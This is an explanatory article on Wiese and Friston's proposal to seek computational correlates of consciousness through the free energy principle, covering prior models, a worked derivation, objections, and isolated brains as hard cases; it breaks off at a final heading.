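# Wanja Wiese and Karl Friston on computational correlates of consciousness

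## Neural and computational correlates of consciousness

Consciousness here means subjective experience. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. For several decades, neuroscientists have looked for the brain activity that accompanies consciousness, which they call the neural correlates of consciousness (NCCs). *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle* (2021) appeared in a special issue of the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*. In it, Wanja Wiese, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, and Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, argue that researchers should also look for computational correlates of consciousness (CCCs), meaning properties of the computations that the brain activity carries out. Researchers should treat these as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, they say, and a machine could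 carry out the right computations without being conscious. To narrow down what a computational explanation of consciousness could look like, they use the free energy principle (FEP), according to which one can describe any system that persists as a distinct thing as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. The FEP applies to single cells as well as human beings, so it is not a theory of consciousness, as Wiese and Friston say at the outset.

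### What counts as a neural correlate

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the standard definition of a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (2000). He defines an NCC as a minimal neural system N whose states map onto states of consciousness, such that a given state of N is sufficient, under certain conditions C, for the corresponding conscious state.

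Chalmers discusses an experiment that illustrates the search for neural correlates. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to report what they saw by pressing bars, then showed each eye a different image. Perception then flips from one image to the other while the stimuli stay the same. Many cells in the primary visual cortex kept responding to the stimuli regardless of what the monkey reported. In the inferior temporal cortex, further along the visual pathway, almost all the relevant cells changed their activity when the monkey's report changed, which made that region the better candidate.

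The word "minimal" in the definition excludes irrelevant tissue. The total state of a person's brain is sufficient for their pain, but researchers looking for the correlate of pain want something narrower than the whole brain. Chalmers does not require an NCC to be necessary, because two different systems might each be sufficient for pain, in which case neither would be necessary. Conditions C limit the claim to a brain that functions normally, though it may receive unusual inputs or mild stimulation. Without that limit, hardly any candidate would qualify. For example, if a surgeon removed the inferior temporal cortex and kept it active in a jar, almost no one would expect it to continue having visual experiences.

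Wiese and Friston take their example from Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who suggested in 1990 that synchronised oscillations at around 40 to 70 hertz in parts of the visual cortex underpin visual consciousness. Here N is the visual cortex, or some part of it, and the relevant states are the oscillations. The example illustrates the form of an NCC hypothesis, but the hypothesis is not a clear success. Hohwy and Seth (2020), in *Predictive processing as a systematic basis for identifying the neural correlates of consciousness*, point out that synchrony does not always accompany conscious contents, and that too much of it abolishes consciousness, as in absence epilepsy.

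### Where the definition runs short

Wiese and Friston raise three challenges for this definition. They do not mean to refute it, only to show where computational correlates would help.

One challenge to the definition of a neural correlate is that consciousness may depend on global dynamics. Under the definition, researchers look for a particular system in a particular state, but some theorists hold that only trajectories, or stretches of activity over time, can correspond to experiences. Measurements give this view some support, since wakefulness, non-REM sleep and anaesthesia differ in how activity across the brain changes from moment to moment. The definition can accommodate these findings, because the minimal system might be the entire brain, but it would then be rather uninformative. A CCC would still be informative, because a computational model can describe the dynamics of a whole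 brain as well as those of a small region.

The mapping from neural states to experiences may also look arbitrary. Chalmers imagines that state N1 goes with seeing a horizontal line and N2 with seeing a vertical one, though nothing about either state suggests a line. Even if these correlations held without exception, they might not help us predict which experience goes with a third state, N3. His remedy in the 2000 paper is to look for systematic correlates, in which relations among neural states mirror relations among experiences, so that we can extrapolate to new cases. Wiese and Friston suggest looking at what the neural activity computes. If the computation helps to explain something that conscious creatures can do, we have some reason why this activity and not some other accompanies consciousness. They concede that this does not directly address the "hard problem", the question of why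 any physical process should come with experience at all.

Unusual cases pose the challenge that matters most for the rest of their argument. Suppose that doctors examine an unresponsive patient for activity that suffices for consciousness in healthy people, and find none. They cannot conclude that the patient is unconscious, since some other activity might also suffice. To rule consciousness out, they would need to know what it requires. Finding the activity would not prove that the patient is conscious either, because an injured brain lies outside conditions C. The extreme case is what philosophers call an island of awareness, a conscious system that neither receives sensory input nor produces behaviour.

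### The search for computational correlates

The idea of a CCC was about 25 years old by 2021. The computer scientists Mathis and Mozer proposed one in *Conscious and Unconscious Perception* (1996). In their earlier *On the Computational Utility of Consciousness*, they had set aside qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and asked how information processing differs when a person is conscious of the information and when they are not. They modelled the mind as a network of specialised modules. Each module produces a fast first interpretation of its input, then settles more slowly into one of a stock of well-formed interpretations, known as attractors. The CCC they proposed is stability, because in their model only states that remain stable for a while enter consciousness.

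Mathis and Mozer tested the model on a 1980 experiment by the psychologist Anthony Marcel, who showed people three words in a row and asked whether the last was a real word. The middle word had two unrelated meanings, as "bank" has. When people saw it for half a second, it sped up their response only if the last word fitted the meaning suggested by the first. They then took 499 milliseconds, against 541 when the words were unrelated and 547 when the last word fitted the other meaning. When the middle word appeared for about 10 milliseconds and a mask kept people from being aware of it, both meanings sped up the response (511 and 520 milliseconds, against 548). The simulated network behaved in the same way. Given time, it settled on one meaning and strengthened only that one. When it was cut short, it briefly activated both and then returned to rest. The match is qualitative, and it shows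 only that stability could distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. Yet Mathis and Mozer had already concluded from their theory that a person can be aware of a state only if it is an attractor.

Atkinson, Thomas and Cleeremans (2000) reviewed theories of consciousness and concluded that the search for computational correlates should complement the search for neural ones. In *Computational correlates of consciousness*, Cleeremans (2005) turned this into a programme of comparing computations that go with awareness with computations that do not. Cleeremans, a psychologist, starts from the possible functions of consciousness. The main one proposed is flexible, adaptive control over action. Others are letting an organism simulate actions before risking them in the world, and helping it to correct errors.

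Two principles follow. The first is that a representation's availability to consciousness depends on its quality, which has three components. Stability is how long the representation stays active. Strength is how many processing units take part in it and how active they are. Distinctiveness is how little it overlaps with representations of similar things. For example, your memory that Brutus the dog bit you yesterday is more distinctive than your knowledge that all dogs are mammals. All three components come in degrees, and Cleeremans holds that availability to consciousness does too.

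However, the quality of a representation is not enough to make it available to consciousness. Patients with blindsight respond correctly to things they say they cannot see, and even strong representations can fail to reach awareness without attention. Cleeremans also considers an artificial network that has learned to detect faces. The network may hold a perfectly stable representation of a face, but this knowledge is only in the network and not available to it as knowledge. The second principle is therefore that availability to consciousness also depends on meta-representation, the extent to which further systems represent the representation itself.

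Wiese and Friston explicitly connect the principles with the functions. Planning and controlling action require high-quality representations. Correcting an error requires a meta-representation, because registering an error means representing another representation as inaccurate.

In *Modeling Working Memory To Identify Computational Correlates of Consciousness*, Reggia, Katz and Davis (2019) built a neural-network model of working memory and asked which mechanisms the model needed, rather than starting from a presumed correlate. Psychologists widely regard working memory as involving conscious processes. The model played a card game in which the player turns over two cards at a time and removes matching pairs. It solved all of the hundreds of random games it played, and the number of rounds it needed grew with the number of cards much as it did for human players.

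Reggia and colleagues identified three mechanisms as candidate computational correlates of consciousness (CCCs). In the first, the network passes through learned sequences of temporarily stable states. In the second, a control module opens and shuts gates that determine, among other things, what working memory stores. In the third, connection weights change immediately, so the network can learn from a single presentation. They also note a problem with the first candidate, because by their definition a CCC must be absent from unconscious processing, but stable states of this general sort probably occur in the spinal circuits that drive rhythmic movement.

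### Why necessary conditions

Wiese and Friston deal with this obstacle by dropping the requirement that a CCC distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. They argue that some of the principles in Cleeremans apply to too many systems to draw that distinction. Under the FEP, only averages over internal states can encode anything about the outside world, so every neural representation has high "strength". Under common simplifying assumptions, minimising free energy also amounts to minimising prediction error, and an error signal is already a meta-representation. Very simple organisms meet both conditions, so anyone who took the principles to be sufficient for consciousness would have to call a single cell conscious.

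Wiese and Friston say that their reading of the notion matches its use in the literature, but this is only partly right. Mathis and Mozer did claim necessity, and Cleeremans calls quality of representation a necessary condition. But Cleeremans, like Reggia and colleagues, defines the search for computational correlates as a search for differences between conscious and unconscious processing. Also, the requirements of the card-game model are not the same as those of consciousness.

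One could accept that no single principle is sufficient and still hope for a bundle of principles that together are. Wiese and Friston doubt that this should be the only goal, and give three reasons for valuing necessary conditions in their own right:

- They can show that consciousness is absent. If consciousness requires a certain computation and a system does not perform it, the question is closed. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”*, had already criticised the standard definition for leaving necessity out.
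- They complement sufficient conditions. For a healthy, wakeful human being, whom nobody doubts to be conscious, it is more informative to learn what suffices. For an unfamiliar animal or a machine, it helps more to know what is required, and other evidence of consciousness gains weight when the system meets the requirements.
- They may reveal what different capacities have in common. If several abilities that seem to depend on consciousness all need the same mechanism, this supports the view that one phenomenon lies behind them. Some philosophers deny this, and would drop the concept from science because researchers measure consciousness in such different ways.

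A necessary condition for consciousness can be true but useless. For example, every conscious being has to persist for some time, but knowing this doesn't help anyone assess a patient. Wiese and Friston admit that minimising free energy is a trivial condition of this kind, because everything that persists meets it.

Wiese and Friston reply that the free energy principle (FEP) should serve as a common language for more specific models, which would supply the content. Researchers would take capacities linked to consciousness, such as working memory or trace conditioning (learning to connect two events separated by a gap in time), and build a minimal model of each in FEP terms. Structural features shared by the models would then be candidates for necessary conditions of consciousness that single cells do not meet. In 2020, Wiese had argued for a similar "minimal unifying model" that would capture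 what existing theories of consciousness agree on. Ideally, a minimal model of one capacity would also be a minimal model of all the others. Wiese and Friston think this unlikely and would settle for some shared core features.

This shows that necessary conditions need not be trivial, but it does not yet produce a useful one, because the paper names the capacities and leaves most of the modelling to future work. A mechanism might also be necessary for working memory and complex learning but not for experience, and perhaps some creature feels pain with neither ability. Chalmers's reason for not requiring necessity also applies here. If two different systems can each produce pain, a condition drawn from the study of one may wrongly exclude the other. A judgement that a system lacks consciousness can be no more secure than the generalisation behind it, and the evidence for that generalisation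 comes from creatures we already take to be conscious.

### Predictive processing as a framework

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Anil Seth had started from the same worry about arbitrary correlates in the same journal a year earlier. Seth had argued in *Explanatory Correlates of Consciousness* (2009) that computational approaches could help the field move from correlation to explanation. Hohwy and Seth propose to do this with predictive processing, a general account of the brain in which it uses an internal model to predict its sensory input. The brain keeps its prediction error low over the long run, either by revising the model or by acting to make the predictions come true. They stress that predictive processing is not a theory of consciousness, and they see this as an advantage because it can explain what a piece of brain activity is for without first appealing to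 the experience that goes with it.

Hohwy and Seth want to solve somewhat different difficulties from those in the 2021 paper. A volunteer in a brain scanner is already conscious, so comparing two percepts shows how one content becomes conscious rather than another, but not why there is any experience at all. A brain state that only leads up to the true correlate or results from it may correlate with the experience just as closely. Most research on NCCs also neglects action, although what we perceive depends on what we do. Hohwy and Seth argue that predictive processing can accommodate global states, particular contents and action. They add that it also accommodates two elements common to many theories of consciousness, the reduction of uncertainty and signals from higher to lower levels of the brain.

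Hohwy and Seth keep the usual aim of finding minimally sufficient neural conditions and look for a principled way to choose among the candidates. Wiese and Friston also want to describe the computations, and they claim more for the FEP than Hohwy and Seth do for predictive processing. They think it offers building blocks for a theory of consciousness as well as a framework for research, because it constrains what it takes to be a conscious system rather than simulate one. But while predictive processing is about brains and already distinguishes between kinds of brain activity, the FEP applies to cells as well as brains, so it needs further assumptions to distinguish conscious systems from others.

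## How the free energy principle treats physical change as inference

The free energy principle applies to cells as well as brains because its derivation assumes little about what a system is made of. Wiese and Friston condense the derivation from Friston's monograph *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019) and from *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (2020), an essay by Friston, Wiese and the sleep researcher Allan Hobson. Friston calls the monograph's introductory physics "not rigorous" but good enough to convey the ideas. The derivation starts from random motion and introduces beliefs only near the end.

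### From random motion to low surprisal

Let x be the joint state of a thing and its surroundings. It changes according to a Langevin equation, which physicists use for systems with noise:

ẋ = f(x) + ω

Here ẋ is the rate at which x changes. The flow f(x) is the part of the change that depends on the current state, and ω is a random fluctuation that averages zero. The size of the fluctuations is Γ.

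Now suppose that the thing persists. It must then keep returning to the same region of states, so anyone who looked at random moments would find it in some states more often than others. The probabilities p(x) of finding it in each state do not change over time, and together they form the steady-state density. The surprisal of a state is I(x) = −ln p(x), which is high for rare states. For p(x) to stay constant, the flow must take this form:

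f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇I(x)

The symbol ∇I(x) stands for the direction in which surprisal rises fastest. The Γ term moves the system the opposite way, towards more probable states, while the Q term makes it circulate among equally probable states. Noise keeps pushing the system into less probable states, and the flow brings it back. For example, a healthy person's temperature fluctuates around 37 °C, and the body corrects the deviations.

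So far this has nothing to do with inference. It is also close to a truism. Since p(x) describes where the system spends its time, moving towards low surprisal means moving towards the states the system is usually in.

### From a boundary to beliefs

The next assumption is that the thing has a Markov blanket, a term the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for networks of variables. The blanket divides x into four parts: external states η, sensory states s, active states a and internal states μ. In a bacterium, these might be the surrounding fluid, the receptors, the swimming machinery and the internal chemistry. The sensory and active states make up the blanket, and external and internal states influence each other only through them. Internal states do not directly influence sensory states, and external states do not directly influence active states.

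It follows that the flow of the internal and active states depends only on the system's own states, π = {s, a, μ}. Writing α for the internal and active states together, we get:

f_α(π) = (Q_α − Γ_α)∇_α I(π)

Each blanket state corresponds to an average internal state and to a probability distribution over external states. Friston and colleagues pair the two, so that each average internal state encodes a distribution q(η) over external states. They call this distribution a belief, using the word broadly enough to ascribe beliefs to a bacterium.

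The pairing works only if different blanket states go with different average internal states. If the inside of a cell did not respond to a signal, for example, its average state would be the same with or without the signal and could encode nothing about it. To secure a one-to-one pairing, Friston and colleagues assume that the internal states have more dimensions than the blanket, which makes such a pairing possible but does not guarantee it.

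The final step introduces variational free energy, F:

F = I(π) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η|π)]

The distribution p(η|π) is the true posterior, the probability of each external state given the system's own states. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, so F can never be lower than surprisal. If q is close to the true posterior, D is near its minimum and hardly affects the slope of F, so F can replace surprisal in the equation for the flow:

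f_α(π) ≈ (Q_α − Γ_α)∇_α F(π)

This is the central result. The system moves as it did before, but because F depends on the belief q, its movement can now be described as revising that belief in response to sensory states.

F can also be split in another way:

F = D[q(η) ‖ p(η)] − E_q[ln p(π|η)]

The first term, complexity, measures how far the belief departs from the prior p(η). The second, accuracy, is the log-probability of the system's own states, averaged over the belief. Free energy is therefore complexity minus accuracy.

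### A worked example

In an example with illustrative numbers, a cell's surroundings contain a toxin with prior probability 0.2. A receptor fires with probability 0.9 if the toxin is there and 0.1 if it is not.

The receptor fires with an overall probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the surprisal of its firing is −ln 0.26 = 1.347 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If it fires, the posterior probability of toxin is 0.18/0.26 = 0.692 by Bayes' rule. The table compares three beliefs the cell might then encode. Inaccuracy is negative accuracy, so F is complexity plus inaccuracy.

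| Belief (toxin, no toxin) | Complexity | Inaccuracy | F | F minus surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the prior (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | 1.863 | 1.863 | 0.516 |
| Moves to the posterior (0.692, 0.308) | 0.566 | 0.781 | 1.347 | 0 |
| Becomes certain of toxin (1, 0) | 1.609 | 0.105 | 1.715 | 0.368 |

Certainty fits the signal best but departs too far from the prior. The posterior gives the best trade-off, and there F equals surprisal.

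While the receptor is firing, changes of belief can lower F only as far as the surprisal, 1.347. Action can lower F further by changing the receptor's input. If the cell swims away and the receptor stops firing, surprisal drops to −ln 0.74 = 0.301. Perception thus lowers F by closing the gap between F and surprisal, and action lowers it by reducing surprisal itself.

### Two information geometries

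Probability distributions can be treated as points in a space. Bell curves, for instance, form a two-dimensional space whose coordinates are the mean and the precision (how narrow the curve is). Information geometry defines distances in such spaces.

Friston and colleagues associate a system's internal states with two spaces in which each point is a probability distribution. In the intrinsic information geometry, the distributions are over the internal states, such as how likely a group of neurons is to fire at a given rate. In the extrinsic information geometry, they are over external states that the internal states encode, such as how likely it is that a line in view is vertical. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) explains that this lets us read a single physical motion as movement in both spaces.

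Wiese and Friston place neural correlates of consciousness (NCCs) in the intrinsic geometry and computational correlates (CCCs) in the extrinsic one, because the computations the FEP ascribes to a system are inferences about the outside world, and an inference is a change in what internal states encode. Even a sophisticated statistic of brain activity describes only the activity. They conclude that some proposed computational correlates are really mathematical descriptions of neural ones. The stability that Mathis and Mozer proposed may be an example, since one can tell that a network has settled without knowing what its activity represents.

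The intrinsic side raises a difficulty because Wiese and Friston hold that NCCs are dynamics, or movements in the intrinsic space, but also note that this movement stops once a system reaches its steady state. The belief, by contrast, moves whenever the blanket states change. Presumably they mean the movement of a brain that starts from a particular state, so that the distribution over its later states takes time to return to the steady state.

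Friston and colleagues say that each of the two geometries can be reduced to the other, because both describe the same underlying dynamics. They add that having both gives a system computational properties but does not by itself make it conscious.

### Information length

Wiese and Friston propose measuring the extrinsic side by information length, the total distance a belief travels. For a belief about two possibilities, a direct move from probability p₁ to probability p₂ has length 2|arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂|. The cell's move from 0.2 to 0.692 has a length of about 1.04. A direct move from certainty in one possibility to certainty in the other would have a length of π, or about 3.14.

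The length includes any detours. If the cell's belief in the toxin rose to 0.9 before falling back to 0.692, the length would be about 2.10, even though the belief would end at the same value. Changes near certainty also add more length than equal changes near 0.5. A move from 0.01 to 0.11 has length 0.48, while one from 0.45 to 0.55 has length 0.20.

Researchers already use several measures of brain signal complexity as indicators of consciousness, and Wiese and Friston point out that none is obviously the correct one. They argue that a measure based on information length could give the existing measures a common justification, even if it turned out to be equivalent to them.

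Nobody appears to have tested the proposal on brain data. Hua, Kim and He (2024), in *Information Geometry Theoretic Measures for Characterizing Neural Information Processing*, used a closely related quantity, the rate at which a distribution changes, and found differences between simulated EEG signals for healthy people and Alzheimer's patients with eyes open and closed. This was an intrinsic measure because the distributions were those of the signals.

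The closest work on encoded beliefs uses neurons in a dish. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (Mayama, Akita and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 experiments on 12 cultures. Two hidden sources determined the probability of electrical pulses at 32 electrodes, and the neurons gradually began to respond differently depending on which source was active. Over 100 sessions, free energy fell while complexity and accuracy both rose, with accuracy rising more than complexity.

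Mayama and colleagues also estimated integrated information, which underlies consciousness according to integrated information theory (IIT). Their estimate correlated more strongly with complexity (0.886) than with accuracy (0.378) or free energy (0.360). For small changes in belief, complexity is roughly half the square of the information length. In the toxin example, this approximation gives 0.54, while the true value is 0.566. But complexity depends only on the initial and final beliefs, so it doesn't reflect any detours between them.

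The experiment by Mayama and colleagues shows what a test of information length would require, though it does not test consciousness and they do not claim that it does. To calculate what the cultures encoded, they used a model in which neural activity is mathematically equivalent to Bayesian inference. A brain recording captures only the activity, so anyone measuring information length would need a similar model and some independent reason to trust it.

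### Why Cleeremans's principles come cheaply

Wiese and Friston claim that even a single cell can have strong representations and meta-representations. The claim about strong representations rests on the derivation's pairing of beliefs with average internal states, and the claim about meta-representations rests on its assumption that beliefs are bell curves, which gives the slope of F the form of a prediction error.

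This argument does not cover stability or distinctiveness, the other components of quality in Cleeremans's account. Strength also comes in degrees, so a brain might still have far more of it than a cell.

The argument also depends on whether a cell really represents anything. Wiese and Friston acknowledge the objection that we can only describe its internal states as if they were representations. They have argued elsewhere that living organisms really represent their world, at least if they have a hierarchical model of it, though they call this claim controversial. Cleeremans could reply that consciousness requires real meta-representation, which may be much rarer than the "as if" kind.

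### Candidates for a unifying model

The minimal unifying model is meant to supply the more demanding conditions that the FEP cannot. Modelling several capacities and looking for shared structure is most promising if consciousness is a natural kind, with a single mechanism behind the abilities it enables. Wiese and Friston regard whether it is a natural kind as an empirical question.

Most recent proposals start from a theory of consciousness rather than from separate capacities. They build on active inference, a more specific theory of how systems minimise free energy through perception and action. In *Consciousness in active inference*, Deane (2021) responds to the complaint that predictive processing is too unconstrained to identify which systems other than awake humans are conscious. Deane proposes that consciousness arises when a system estimates, over several timescales, how reliably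 its actions bring about the outcomes it needs.

Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025), in *A beautiful loop*, propose three conditions:

- **A world model.** The system simulates a world, and this determines what it can know or act upon. In an interview with the magazine Asterisk, *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, one of the three explains that learned beliefs meet incoming signals and errors, and the resulting posteriors make up the reality a person experiences.
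- **Competition between inferences.** Only inferences that coherently reduce long-term uncertainty enter the world model. Laukkonen and colleagues call this "Bayesian binding".
- **Epistemic depth.** The system shares its beliefs throughout itself in a recurrent loop, so that the world model comes to contain the knowledge that it exists. They distinguish this from self-consciousness.

To formalise the proposal, they add a "hyper-model" that controls precision, the weight given to each belief or signal, at every level of inference.

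These conditions are much harder to meet than minimising free energy. A bacterium may have a rudimentary model of its surroundings, but it is hard to see how it could have epistemic depth. This makes the proposal informative in the way Wiese and Friston wanted, but it does not show that the conditions are necessary. Laukkonen and colleagues did not derive them by comparing minimal models of separate capacities, and a creature without epistemic depth might still feel pain.

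It is also unclear whether self-reference is enough for consciousness. *From Physics to Sentience* (2024), a comment by Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues on another of Friston's papers, warns that not every self-referential system is conscious. The mechanism behind epistemic depth is unsettled too. *Awareness of being*, a computational study of mindfulness, suggests that epistemic depth might arise when a system attends to its own modes of thinking, but calls the connection speculative. *Active Inference as a Computational Framework for Consciousness* (2022), a wider review of such models, judges them preliminary and calls for tests on new neural data.

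### Objections to the principle

One objection is that the FEP only redescribes physical systems as if they performed inference. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues make a version of this objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They argue that finding a Markov blanket in Pearl's sense, as a feature of a statistical model, does not establish that there is a blanket in the sense of a real boundary between an organism and its environment.

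Wiese (2022) replied to Bruineberg and colleagues in *Does the metaphysical dog wag its formal tail?*. Wiese takes them to claim that philosophical arguments using the FEP depend essentially on Markov blankets and tend to draw strong metaphysical conclusions from innocuous formal assumptions. Wiese rejects both claims.

The 2020 essay supports Wiese on the second claim. In it, Friston and colleagues write that one could equally say a lectern believes that the best way to persist is to do nothing, though it has no such belief. They add that the mathematics does not settle whether a system with a Markov blanket has a mind. The first claim is harder to dismiss for this essay, since its main thesis, "Markovian monism", is that if systems with Markov blankets have mental properties, they have them partly because of the blanket.

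A calculation in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) sharpens the "as if" objection. When inference is exact, free energy equals surprisal, as in the middle row of the table, so one can write the surprisal of any outcome as a free energy under a suitable model. Tanabe points out that this is only algebra and does not show that a neural system has such a model or updates any beliefs.

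Tanabe also compared two networks of three units, one wired as a single loop and the other as a linked pair plus a unit connected only to itself. When all units are on, both networks have the same probabilities for the next state and therefore the same expected free energy (0.57 bits). But the integrated information of the whole network is 0.49 for the loop and zero for the other. So two systems can make the same predictions at a given moment and still differ in a causal property that some theorists identify with consciousness. This result concerns predictions from only one state, and a richer model could capture the wiring.

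In *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?* (2022), Miguel Aguilera and colleagues object to the mathematics itself. They examined linear systems with noise, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. The conditions for a Markov blanket and the restrictions on circulating flow held only for a narrow range of parameters. The systems that met these requirements lacked the asymmetries between perception and action that are normal in living things. They also found that the derivation assumes that the motion of the average state equals the average of the motions. The two can differ when the internal state depends on the system's history as well as on the present signal.

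Wiese's reply to Bruineberg and colleagues concerns the philosophical use of the FEP, so it does not address this objection. If brains do not meet the conditions, the derivation cannot guarantee that they have an extrinsic geometry. Researchers might still find evidence that particular neural activity encodes beliefs about the world. That evidence, rather than the fact that brains persist, would then justify the distinction between the activity and what it encodes.

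Critics also say that the FEP is too general to be falsified. Kearney's *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports Friston's reply that the FEP is a mathematical construct, for which falsifiability is not a clear goal. Active inference, by contrast, can be tested. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), by Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues including Friston, describes an experiment on a necessary condition of the kind Wiese and Friston favour. The hypothesis is that what a person is conscious of changes only if active inference takes place.

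The experiment uses motion-induced blindness, in which a moving pattern makes a stationary target vanish from awareness. In the active condition, people look towards the place where the target disappeared. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while the display shifts to reproduce the same visual input. In both conditions, they press a button when the target reappears. If the hypothesis is right, the target should reappear sooner in the active condition. In December 2025, laboratories in Melbourne and Jena were collecting data.

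Robinson and colleagues argue that finding no difference would count strongly against the hypothesis. A positive result would be less decisive. The passive condition only reduces active inference, since removing it entirely might make a person unconscious, and the rival theories in the study are also compatible with an effect of action on awareness.

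## Isolated brains and computer simulations as hard cases

Wiese and Friston consider two hard cases: a brain that might be conscious even though it receives no sensory input and produces no behaviour, and a computer that might perform every computation a conscious brain performs and still not be conscious. The isolated brain seems hard to reconcile with the free energy principle (FEP), which Friston developed for systems that sense and act.

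### Candidates for islands of awareness

Some people remain conscious despite having very little contact with the world. Dreamers barely register their surroundings, and patients with severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, can lose all movement and much of their sensation. Some of these patients later recall being vividly conscious. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini asked whether consciousness could also occur in complete isolation. They considered brains kept alive outside the body, surgically disconnected hemispheres and lab-grown brain tissue.

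Vrselja and colleagues removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and supplied them with oxygen and nutrients for several hours. Neurons regained some functions and synapses were spontaneously active, but there was no sign of activity across the brain as a whole. Bayne and colleagues point out that the preservative solution inhibited neural activity, so we cannot infer from the experiment what an uninhibited brain would do.

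In a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect a diseased hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The other hemisphere still supports consciousness. Whether the isolated one could too depends partly on what the thalamus and brainstem contribute. If they only activate the cortex, artificial stimulation might replace them. But if their activity is itself part of the basis of consciousness, an isolated hemisphere cannot be conscious, though a whole brain outside the body still could be.

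Cerebral organoids are small structures grown from stem cells. Some produce electrical waves that partly resemble the EEG of premature babies. Organoids have no blood vessels. They have also never interacted with the outside world, so they cannot be conscious if consciousness requires a history of such interaction. However, they have not suffered the damage that surgery does to a hemisphere.

Researchers cannot detect an island of awareness from behaviour or from the brain's response to speech or sound. Bayne and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the complexity of brain activity. To calculate the perturbational complexity index (PCI), researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the electrical response is. The index has detected consciousness during dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, after which people can report their experiences. Measures of spontaneous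 EEG, which need no pulse, also track the loss of consciousness in sleep and anaesthesia.

It is unclear whether these measures carry over to isolated tissue. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, point out that slices of cortex score 0.2 on an adapted version of the PCI, which would indicate unconsciousness in a person. But the score may not mean the same thing in a slice, just as a body temperature of 40 °C means fever in a person but is normal in a bird. To recalibrate the index for isolated tissue, researchers would need reports of experience, which such tissue by definition cannot give.

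Bayne, Seth and Massimini, in a reply published alongside the paper by Cecconi and colleagues, say that the slice scores come from a different technique at a different scale. They add that anyone who ascribes consciousness to animals already relies on markers validated in humans. Isolated brain tissue also consists of neurons, so one can set aside the worry that consciousness depends on a particular material, which one can't do for computers.

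### Why isolation favours low complexity

Wiese and Friston base their account of an isolated brain on the sleeping brain. Free energy has two terms, accuracy and complexity, and accuracy depends on sensory input. When the input stops, the complexity term mainly determines how the system's internal states change. A sleeping brain can reduce complexity by removing redundant parameters from its model of the world, and an isolated brain should do the same.

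The cell in the toxin example is the simplest case of this effect. Without a working receptor, it gets no evidence that would shift it from its prior, so its free energy is lowest when complexity is zero.

The free energy principle implies that isolated systems minimise complexity. This seems to clash with evidence that conscious brains show high complexity, even in dreams. An isolated brain that followed the principle would apparently look unconscious.

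Wiese and Friston reply that systems minimise the difference between complexity and accuracy, rather than complexity alone. In a complex world, only complex beliefs can be accurate. Complexity therefore rises with accuracy, and the system can appear to be maximising complexity. This happened both in the cell with a working receptor and in the neuronal cultures that Mayama and colleagues studied, where complexity rose while free energy fell.

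An isolated brain, or "island", has no current input for its model to explain accurately. But Wiese and Friston argue that the model must account for all the input the island has ever received or will receive, so a good model of a complex world will show high complexity even during temporary isolation. They conclude that high signal complexity is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness in a complex world. Evidence that an island is conscious could come from measurements of signal complexity, and from models showing that the island would minimise free energy once its isolation ended.

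### Three kinds of complexity

The reply is less convincing once we separate three quantities that the 2021 paper treats as closely related.

Lempel-Ziv complexity is a property of a signal. The algorithm that computes it reads a string of ones and zeros and starts a new piece whenever a new pattern appears. The string 0101010101010101 breaks into three pieces, while 0011010111000101 breaks into six and is therefore more complex.

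Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the signal. Lempel-Ziv complexity gives only an upper bound on it, which can be far above the true value. For instance, a short program can generate the digits of π, but their Lempel-Ziv complexity is about as high as that of a random sequence.

Statistical complexity, the term in the free energy formula, is a property of beliefs and doesn't depend on the form of the signal that carries them. Suppose each 1 in the two strings above stands for a burst of neural activity. Both strings contain eight ones, so their average activity is the same. The FEP pairs beliefs with average internal states, so both strings could encode the same belief and have the same statistical complexity, although one has twice the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the other.

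Wiese and Friston write that algorithmic complexity is "exactly the same quantity" that underlies free energy. But in a footnote they call the relation between minimising surprisal and minimising algorithmic complexity "not straightforward" and claim only an indirect link. They also mention Giulio Ruffini's hypothesis that conscious activity maximises Lempel-Ziv complexity while minimising algorithmic complexity. If Ruffini is right, the clash disappears without any appeal to accuracy, because these are two different quantities.

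Distinguishing the three also weakens the claim that consciousness in a complex world requires high Lempel-Ziv complexity. A system that encodes many different beliefs must pass through many different average states, so its signal must have at least some variety. But nobody has shown that this minimum is high.

The reply is weakest on isolation itself. In the statistical sense, the cell without a receptor has zero complexity no matter how intricate its prior is. An island stays complex only if we count what it has learned about the lasting structure of the world, which it keeps when input stops. But a person has the same stored knowledge in dreamless sleep as when dreaming, and is about as cut off, while the complexity of their brain signals differs between the two states. A good model of a complex world therefore cannot explain the difference.

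Wiese and Friston offer another link between the free energy principle and complex signals. They argue that systems that minimise surprisal tend to wander along unpredictable paths between familiar regions of their state space, which they call dynamical complexity. They leave open when such systems show much of it and when they show little, and we would need to know this to tell whether an isolated brain is dreaming.

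### Recordings from isolated hemispheres

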